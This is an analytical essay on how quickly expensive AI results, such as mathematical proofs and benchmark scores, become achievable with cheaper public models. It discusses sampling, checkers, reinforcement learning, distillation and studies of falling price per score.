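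Among released models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has come closest to reproducing OpenAI's solution to the unit-distance problem. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) ran it on the problem without internet access, in a scaffold that generates many strategies in parallel, looks for flaws in each and combines what survives. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had written a 22-page draft, independently arriving at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution. The model is unlikely to have seen the proof in training, because Rybin was already discussing Gemini 3.1 Pro nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

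The match is still imperfect. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound of the required form, which is weaker than claiming a verified proof, and they picked the problem after its solution was public. The draft also came from a scaffold rather than ordinary use of a cheap product. When exploring open problems, the scaffold sometimes starts with slightly over 100 candidate strategies, then uses more compute to criticise and merge them. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a benchmark of 300 research-level theorems from 30.3% to 54.0%, so the model alone should not get credit for the draft.

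GPT-6 Astra would allow a better test. OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, three weeks before the unit-distance announcement, and anybody can buy access to it. An evaluator could run it many times without internet access and compare its success rate with OpenAI's chart.

Released models have also contributed to discoveries. In July 2026 Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge had also worked for almost a year on the equations of fluid motion with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Willison, they used Claude and Codex extensively, running Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler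 problem with an outside force.

In the fluid work, two specialists using commercial tools reached a closely related result before the 10,000 agents had started. The specialists supplied expertise that an unaided model would lack, so the case does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol can do alone. It does suggest that counting only exact, unaided reproductions would understate what people can achieve with public models.

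### Claude Mythos Preview

Benchmark scores are easier to compare than proofs. Anthropic published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, calling it the company's most capable model to date, but restricted who could use it. On 9 July OpenAI put its GPT-5.6 family on general sale in three sizes. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026):

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
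|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | restricted access | $30 | $15 | $6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 87.9% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| ExploitBench (computer security) | 74.2% | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% |

After 93 days, Sol had equalled Mythos Preview on science questions, beaten it on web research and come within a point of it on security. Sol was far behind on software engineering, but Claude Fable 5, which was also on sale by then and cost $50 per million output tokens, scored 80% on that test. For each of the four tests, customers could therefore buy a model that matched Mythos Preview or came very close. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model in OpenAI's comparison, did as well or nearly as well as Mythos Preview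 on all four, with 94.1% on science questions, 88% on web research, 80.3% on software engineering and 78% on security. OpenAI's table lists no terms of sale for Mythos 5, so these scores don't show that customers could buy a single model that matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview on every test.

The cheapest model kept nearly all of Mythos Preview's science score on GPQA Diamond but less than half of its security score on ExploitBench. A forecaster who looked only at GPQA Diamond would have concluded that a model priced at $6 per million tokens already matched Mythos Preview's abilities, but on ExploitBench a model priced at $30 barely matched them.

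By September no gap remained on that test, as OpenAI had reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which cost $50 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale two months later at $40, the same price as Claude Fable 5.2, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026).

However, OpenAI ran its July security tests with reduced safeguards. It says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for verified users. An ordinary customer therefore could not get all of the performance that the ExploitBench score measures, even though the price was public.

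The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyber attacks from start to finish. A later model might therefore match one version and not the other.

### The delays compared

The table compares these cases with o3-preview. The delay is the time from the announcement to the first match by a public model, except in the first row, where the later systems were also experimental.

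| System and date | Result | Known spending | First match | Delay | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | IMO silver, 28 points | Not public | OpenAI's and Google's gold-level systems, July 2025 | 12 months | Formal languages gave way to ordinary language |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | About $4,560 per puzzle | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Just under 12 months | Newer models may be overfitting to the test |
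| OpenAI's and Google's systems, July 2025 | IMO gold, 35 points | Cost not public; Google's kept to 4.5 hours | Not established | Unknown | Google sold a lighter version of Deep Think |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro | Restricted access | Claude Fable 5, by July 2026 | 3 months or less | Same developer |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 74.2% on ExploitBench | Restricted access | GPT-5.6 Sol nearly, July 2026; GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3 to 5 months | OpenAI reduced its safeguards for the July test |
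| OpenAI's internal model, May 2026 | Unit-distance disproof | Perhaps $100 to $540 for the successful attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro in part, by September 2026 | No full match established | Heavy scaffold; solution already public |
| OpenAI's internal model, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion output tokens, millions of dollars | Not established | Unknown | Staff steered the agents |

In the clear cases where a public model matched an expensive result, it did so within a year. This supports treating expensive results as early warnings, but the cases are few and are not a random sample, because developers publicise their successes. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and some others. About 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens went on work other than Navier–Stokes, and that work produced the Euler proof. If all the attempts had failed, the public might never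 have heard of them. Outsiders also rarely learn when a company abandons a demonstrated system because it could not make it affordable. In those cases, a cheaper match would come later than the current average or never.

Leaving out the newest results because they have not yet been matched also makes the average delay look shorter. Three months after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a forecaster could not yet know whether a cheaper model would match the result in six months or six years, so it would be premature to count the case as a failure.

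The cases also differ in what made the original result hard to get. o3-preview's higher score took heavy sampling, so a cheaper match depended on later models needing far less compute. If Rybin's estimate is roughly right, the unit-distance disproof was affordable from the start for anyone with access to the model. In that case, the public is mainly waiting for OpenAI or a rival to sell a model as good, which is partly a commercial and safety decision. The Navier–Stokes result needed both a better model and millions of dollars of compute. At the $10 per million output tokens that Willison lists for GPT-6.2 Sol, 130 billion tokens would still cost $1.3 million, and a weaker model might not find the proof with that many tokens.

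It also gets harder over time to test cheaper models fairly on the research results. The unit-distance proof is on the internet, and Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, has submitted the theorem to a public collection of problems for Lean, so a model trained after May 2026 may have memorized the construction. Private work can leak into training as well. OpenAI said that none of its researchers or agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. But it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, which would mean the experimental system was trained partly on data from people using the cheaper one.

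## What turns an expensive capability into a cheap one?

Cheaper models can match an expensive result because they succeed more often, use fewer tokens or pay less for each token. If checking an answer is free and never goes wrong, the average cost of a correct answer is

cost per correct answer = (tokens per attempt × cost per token) / p

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and each attempt uses 50,000 tokens at $10 per million, or $0.50. A correct answer then costs $25 on average. If training raises p to 40%, the cost falls to $1.25. Halving the tokens and halving the price per token brings it down to about 31 cents, an eightieth of the original cost. If p is zero, the model can't solve the problem at any price, and only a change in the model itself will help.

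### Repeated sampling needs a checker

An unreliable model can produce an impressive result if it gets enough attempts. With p = 2%, a hundred attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The system still has to find that answer among about 98 wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, therefore writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct answer exists) × P(the system picks it, given that it exists)

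Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it does not make the system better at picking the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the MATH set of mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share it got right was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

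A checker that accepts wrong answers limits the score. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. With p = 2%, correct answers make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0098), or 67%, of accepted answers. A hundred attempts then succeed 64% of the time instead of 87%, by Iyengar's formula, and no number of attempts can beat 67%. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the limit is 29%. Rejecting correct answers does less harm because the system can make up for it with more attempts, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out.

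Adding more checkers has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test each fooled at least six of the eight AI judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several weak checkers and narrowed by 14.5% on average the gap between producing a correct answer and picking it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that cheap, accurate and hard-to-fool checkers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules.

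The pass@k formula overestimates success when p is an average over problems that vary in difficulty, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate on MATH is 27% per attempt, for which the formula gives 96% after ten attempts, but Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%.

### Training on the successes

A developer can make an ability cheaper by training the model on its successful attempts, so that the next version needs fewer attempts to succeed. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes complete video-game projects from a one-paragraph brief. The model wrote eight candidates per brief, a program kept those that launched without errors, and the researchers retrained the model on them along with 111 reference projects. After three rounds, the share of candidates that launched had risen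 from 8.8% to 42.2% on kinds of game left out of the training, so getting one that launched took about 2.4 candidates on average, down from about 11.

The gain depended on how strict the check was. The strict check accepted 73 of the first 888 candidates, while a lenient one accepted 887. When the researchers used the lenient check to choose the same number of projects, the first round of training brought no improvement.

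Reinforcement learning (RL) also makes use of the failures. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) explains that if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail in 85% of groups. RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves sometimes.

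### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

If RL only made existing successes more frequent, a laboratory could sample its current model many times to forecast which capabilities training would make cheap. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that RL works this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

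A plausible reason is that RL concentrates the model on approaches that earned rewards, so the model stops trying rarer ones that would have solved other problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that short RL mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. After RL, a small model solved 29 school-level problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

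Part of the dispute is about lucky guesses. Many contest problems have a small whole number as the answer, so a model that makes enough attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if an AI judge also accepted its reasoning. By that measure, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

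Later results are mixed, even within one subject. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) still found a 5% gain from RL at 128 attempts on a programming test, compared with 1.2% on a mathematics contest. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on contest mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter base model never did.

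The best explanation so far is that RL enables a model to solve new problems when the training problems are hard for it but it can sometimes solve them. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On those familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

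Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their model had learned to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its 256-token limit. Before RL, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. During RL, it began to combine several rules into a single valid step, and it could then solve such problems within 16 attempts. These solutions were also shorter, so the training made the model both more capable and more efficient.

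Sampling the current model many times therefore gives a conservative forecast. Most tasks it solves occasionally are good candidates for cheaper, more reliable performance, and some tasks it never solves may become solvable too.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model, the student, on answers from an expensive system, the teacher. The teacher works through many problems with as much sampling and search as the developer will pay for, and a checker or a vote removes the bad answers. The student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token, usually including the reasoning. It can learn to produce in one attempt solutions that the teacher found only after many attempts.

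The student can also learn approaches it would not have found on its own. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts. A small amount of teaching can be enough. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 hard problems, half of which the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions and then applied RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

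Suppose the teacher model costs $20 per answer and the student costs $0.20. If the developer buys 10,000 training answers for $200,000, it recovers that money after the student has answered about 10,100 questions in the teacher's place, leaving aside the cost of the training itself. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes the inference compute a developer uses to serve customers from the inference compute it uses in its own training programme. At $26 per puzzle, o3-preview's cheaper setting was expensive for a product but would have been affordable as a source of training data.

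Distillation has limits. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size also probably cannot be good general agents, however good their training is.

Training by imitation can even leave a model able to solve fewer problems. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same 200 questions, one by imitating worked examples and the other by RL. They tested both on 100 questions that required two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each question. The imitating copy solved 73, fewer than the 77 solved by the original model. The RL copy solved nine questions that the imitating copy did not, and the reverse was true of one.

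### The exchange between training and inference compute

With RL and distillation, a developer spends more on training so that each use costs less. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Once the search is down to a single position, more training can't reduce it further.

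Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. However, the compute used for training is spread over all later games.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) gives rough estimates for language models. Pre-training is the initial training on predicting text.

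| Type of training | 10 times the training replaces | 100 times the training replaces |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero training in Hex | 15 times the search | 225 times the search |
| Pre-training of language models | about 32 times the inference | about 1,000 times the inference |
| RL training of language models | about 3 times the inference | about 10 times the inference |

Ord cites both Jones and Epoch AI for the figure of 1,000, but Jones's ratio compounds to only 225, so the pre-training estimate is less secure than if the two sources agreed.

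Training a model more to reduce its inference costs saves money only if people use the model enough. Ten times as much training adds nine times the original training bill. At Jones's ratio, it also cuts the inference bill to one fifteenth, so the developer saves money only if it would otherwise spend at least 9.6 times as much on inference as on the original training.

Scaling up RL was much better value at first because RL was such a small part of the training bill. In an example from Ord, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, and replaces a threefold increase in inference. This saves money if the inference bill would otherwise exceed about 13.5% of the cost of pre-training. But when RL already costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5 to avoid the same threefold increase in inference.

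### Cheaper hardware and serving

Developers can also lower the cost of each token without making the model more capable. New chips do more computation per dollar. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Other methods compress the memory a model needs for long texts, or let it skip some of the computation on them.

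Epoch AI adds that models can learn to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score that December, though at a higher price per token. How much reasoning can be shortened depends on the task, but cheaper chips and better serving reduce the cost of almost everything a model does, including long searches that training has not shortened.

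### Ord's argument about reasoning models

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, by Ord, attributes most of the improvement in reasoning models to longer answers, which add to the cost of every use. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length before answering, with an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its base model. Ord fitted a line to Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate the model's score at the base model's length. The difference between that estimate and the base model's score is the gain from training. The rest of the gain came from writing longer answers, up to 30 times as long on one test.

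| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Experiments with agents support the same conclusion. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents lost much of their lead over base models, and sometimes fell behind, when they had fewer steps. On a programming test, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% of those that followed a mistake. It had become better at recovering from errors, which takes extra steps. A product that limits its agents to a few steps would lose much of this benefit.

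Ord also used OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 to compare the gains from scaling RL and inference. On a mathematics contest, using 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before further gains from RL became expensive.

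The percentages in the table depend on the order of counting. Ord counts the gain from training first and the gain from longer output second. If the base model were instead given 30 times as many tokens before any RL and could not use them, its score would hardly change, and almost the whole gain would then be attributed to training. Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning productive. The 82% is therefore best read as the share of the gain that users have to pay for each time they use the model, not as a sign that training caused only 18%.

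A model may also write more because it is doing bigger tasks. If an AI uses $1 of compute on a task that would cost $100 to have a person do, and its successor uses $10 of compute on a $1,000 task, compute spending has risen tenfold but the ratio of AI cost to human cost is still 1%. Redwood Research argues that only gains from raising this ratio should count as inference scaling. By that definition, longer answers alone do not show that AI is becoming less competitive with human labour.

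Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, but doubts that they will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. It also sees little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 chart, and a better RL method can get more than twice the improvement from the same increase in compute, at least in smaller experiments. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that brute-force sampling produces lines similar to those on the o1 chart, so the chart's shape can't show how much better o1's reasoning was.

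The strongest point against Ord's more pessimistic conclusion is that RL can raise the level at which scores plateau. Epoch AI notes that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, so an exchange rate between RL and inference cannot be calculated for those tasks. Scores on tests such as FrontierMath have also risen a lot since Ord wrote. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that rise came from RL, so it can't be used to determine the exchange rate, but it does make it hard to believe that cheap progress was about to end.

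### When an expensive result should stay expensive

Transfer is likely to fail when the laboratory had a checker that users lack. If the laboratory tries a thousand programs against a benchmark's hidden tests and counts a success when any of them passes, it is reporting pass@1,000. Users without those tests have to choose a program by some weaker method, which in the Llama experiment gave a success rate of about 41% instead of 98%. The developer may be able to overcome this by using the checker in training. After such training, Zhou and colleagues' model became more likely to write a working game on its first attempt without a checker. Developers can do this in programming and formal mathematics, but much less easily in law or design, where they have no cheap and reliable check to train with.

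Transfer to other work may also fail if the developer trained the system on data from the test, as OpenAI did when it trained o3-preview on public ARC puzzles. A cheaper model with similar training might match o3-preview's score and still be poor at unfamiliar puzzles. How far training carries over varies a lot. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after RL on search questions. Zhang and colleagues found that RL could carry a skill into a new setting if 1% of the pre-training data had come from that setting, but not if only 0.1% had. When Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment on logic circuits, the shortcuts they studied carried over more easily, and a language model applied them to a type of problem that its training had never required.

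Some answers also require a search that can't be shortened. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director's name before it can look up the person. Zhai and colleagues point out that repeated attempts with only one search each can't make up for the missing second search. Training might make each search more efficient, but the model still needs two unless it already knows the director. A random password is a more extreme case, because a wrong guess rules out only that one password. The cost of guessing it falls only as computation gets cheaper.

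A cheap model can learn the Navier–Stokes proof from a published copy and still be unable to find another proof like it. To make finding such proofs cheap, a developer would probably need to train a model on many successful searches on comparable problems, and the Navier–Stokes proof provides only one.

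## How fast does the price of a given score fall?

Once one model has reached a score, later models usually reach it for less. Researchers measure the fall by finding the cheapest way to get that score at different dates. The price of a score y on a given date is the smallest s⁻¹(y) among all the models on sale by then. Suppose model A can score 75% for $0.30 a question and 80% for $1, while a newer model B can score 75% for $0.05 but never gets past 78%. When B goes on sale, the price of 75% falls from $0.30 to $0.05 a question, but the price of 80% stays at $1.

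Estimates of how much the price falls each year range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold. Much of that variation is because researchers priced different things.

### Epoch AI's study of September 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measures how fast the price of a given score fell on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. The Chinese business site Huxiu describes the method in *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026). Roodman plotted score against cost for each model, overlaid the curves, and found the lowest cost of reaching each score at each date. This method accounts for the number of tokens used as well as their price, so a model whose tokens are ten times cheaper is still more expensive to run if it needs thirty times as many.

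The central estimate is that the price of a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the price remains, which is the 13-fold yearly fall in Epoch's headline. The rate varies with the subject and with how long ago a model first reached the score, according to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*:

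| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 times |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 times |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75 times |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone sells a new level of performance, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down quickly. Later, less of that premium is left.

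The price does not always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Someone who applied the average rate of decline to FrontierMath in early 2026 would have predicted costs that were too low for months, until the drop brought actual costs much closer to the prediction.

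Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached it for an average of $0.30 per question. GPT-5.6 Luna reached it in July 2026 for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall by their calculation. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 pays for about 67 output tokens, ignoring the cost of reading the question. Luna must therefore have answered with almost no written reasoning.

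Roodman and Bye date o3 in this example to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 itself on 16 April. The price fell about 100-fold per year measured from the January date, and about 210-fold per year from the April date. Both rates are far faster than the average, so the example illustrates the steep early fall better than the typical rate. TechSpot gives Epoch's main threshold on GPQA Diamond as 81.25%, which may well be the same threshold as the 75% figure. The test has four options per question, so a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 81.25% on average.

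### Why other estimates differ

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues made an earlier estimate for Epoch AI in 2025. They took the score of an older model, such as GPT-4, on one of six benchmarks and tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that did at least as well. The price of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored 53%. The fitted trend for that score was a 40-fold fall per year. Across all the scores they tracked, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

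The extreme rates are less informative than they look. In Epoch's table, the 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released within seven months. The listed price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the yearly rate extends that fall at the same speed for another five months. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. The 9-fold rate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test, covers 18 months.

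These are also prices per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this. They took the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch's tests and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

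where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and t is time in years. The β₁ term allows for better models costing more. That leaves β₂ as the yearly change in price between models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a sensible buyer would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Fall per year | 90% confidence interval |
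|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a rising price. This uncertainty matters for forecasting because software work is closer than multiple-choice science questions to what people pay AI agents to do.

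They also found that the price falls faster for higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits Roodman's finding that the price falls fastest at first, since the highest scores are usually the most recently reached.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting tokens, starting later and including many more models. But Roodman also counted tokens and got a higher average rate, so token counting can't explain the difference between those two studies. One likely reason is that Roodman had score curves, which could be used to estimate what Luna would cost if it only had to match o3, whereas Gundlach and colleagues mostly recorded each model at the settings Epoch happened to use. A strong model run with little compute is often the cheapest way to reach an old score. Roodman's data also run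 into 2026, when FrontierMath costs dropped.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports one of the slower declines. It uses 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and estimates each model's quality from its benchmark scores. Over 2025 and 2026, the price per token of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, measured the way statistical agencies track software prices. At constant quality, the price per token fell 2.08-fold a year (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

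Zhu's index covers the whole market, and most models on sale are not the best value at anything. When Gundlach and colleagues put such models back into their sample, the yearly price fall shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on the mathematics test. An economist measuring what customers pay needs something like Zhu's index, but Roodman's approach is better for estimating when an expensive result becomes affordable, because a buyer needs only one cheap model that can do the job.

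### The best score gets more expensive

While the price of a fixed score falls, the price of the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by between 3 and 18 times per year, depending on the benchmark. In their example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the record by one point takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The range is rough because their sample has only five to seven record-holders per benchmark.

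Each record therefore tends to start at a higher price than the last. Suppose this year's record costs $1,000 per task and next year's costs $10,000, a rise within Gundlach and colleagues' range. If both prices then fall 13-fold per year, this year's record reaches $10 in 1.8 years. Next year's takes 2.7 years and starts a year later, so it reaches $10 about 3.7 years from now, almost two years after this year's record does.

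To see how much of the improvement in scores depends on higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the yearly trend in scores with the trend at constant cost. Holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but reduced it by less than a fifth on the mathematics and software tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on those two tests without directly raising the cost of each answer. These are correlations among models on sale, so they do not show what any one model would have scored on a smaller budget.

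### How long until a $1,000 result costs $10?

If the price falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to go from C₀ to C₁ is

years = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

From $1,000 to $10 is a hundredfold fall, so at Roodman's central rate it takes ln(100) / ln(13), or about 1.8 years. TechSpot notes that lithium batteries took from 1991 to 2024 to fall in price by the same factor. The answer changes a good deal with the rate:

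| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Years from $1,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, a score that a model has just reached | 75 times | 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA Diamond scores | 31 times | 1.3 |
| Roodman, average | 13 times | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond overall | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| Roodman and Bye, a score two years old | 4.7 times | 3.0 |
| Zhu, price per token at constant quality | 2.08 times | 6.3 |
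| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA Diamond scores | 1.7 times | 8.7 |

The bottom two rows describe the whole market and the easiest scores, so they are poor guides to the price of a new experimental result. The top row overstates how fast that price falls, because the initial rate does not last. If the logarithm of the yearly factor declines evenly from Roodman and Bye's 75-fold to their 4.7-fold over two years, the price of a new result takes about 1.4 years to fall a hundredfold. A range of one and a half to three years seems reasonable for such a fall, but there is a real chance that the actual time will be outside it. For GPQA Diamond alone, Gundlach and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1 years.

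The price can fall much faster in single cases, as it did with the roughly 390-fold drop on ARC-AGI-1. The starting price may also be wrong. ARC Prize's estimates for o3-preview differ by about a factor of ten, and if prices fall 13-fold per year, an error of that size shifts the estimated date when a score reaches a given price by almost 11 months.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula requires a starting price, and a score that no model has reached does not have one. A forecaster has to predict the first success by other means. The rates also come from models that customers could buy, so applying them to an experimental system that has reached the score assumes that the developer or a rival will sell something comparable. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons could delay the start of the price decline by months.

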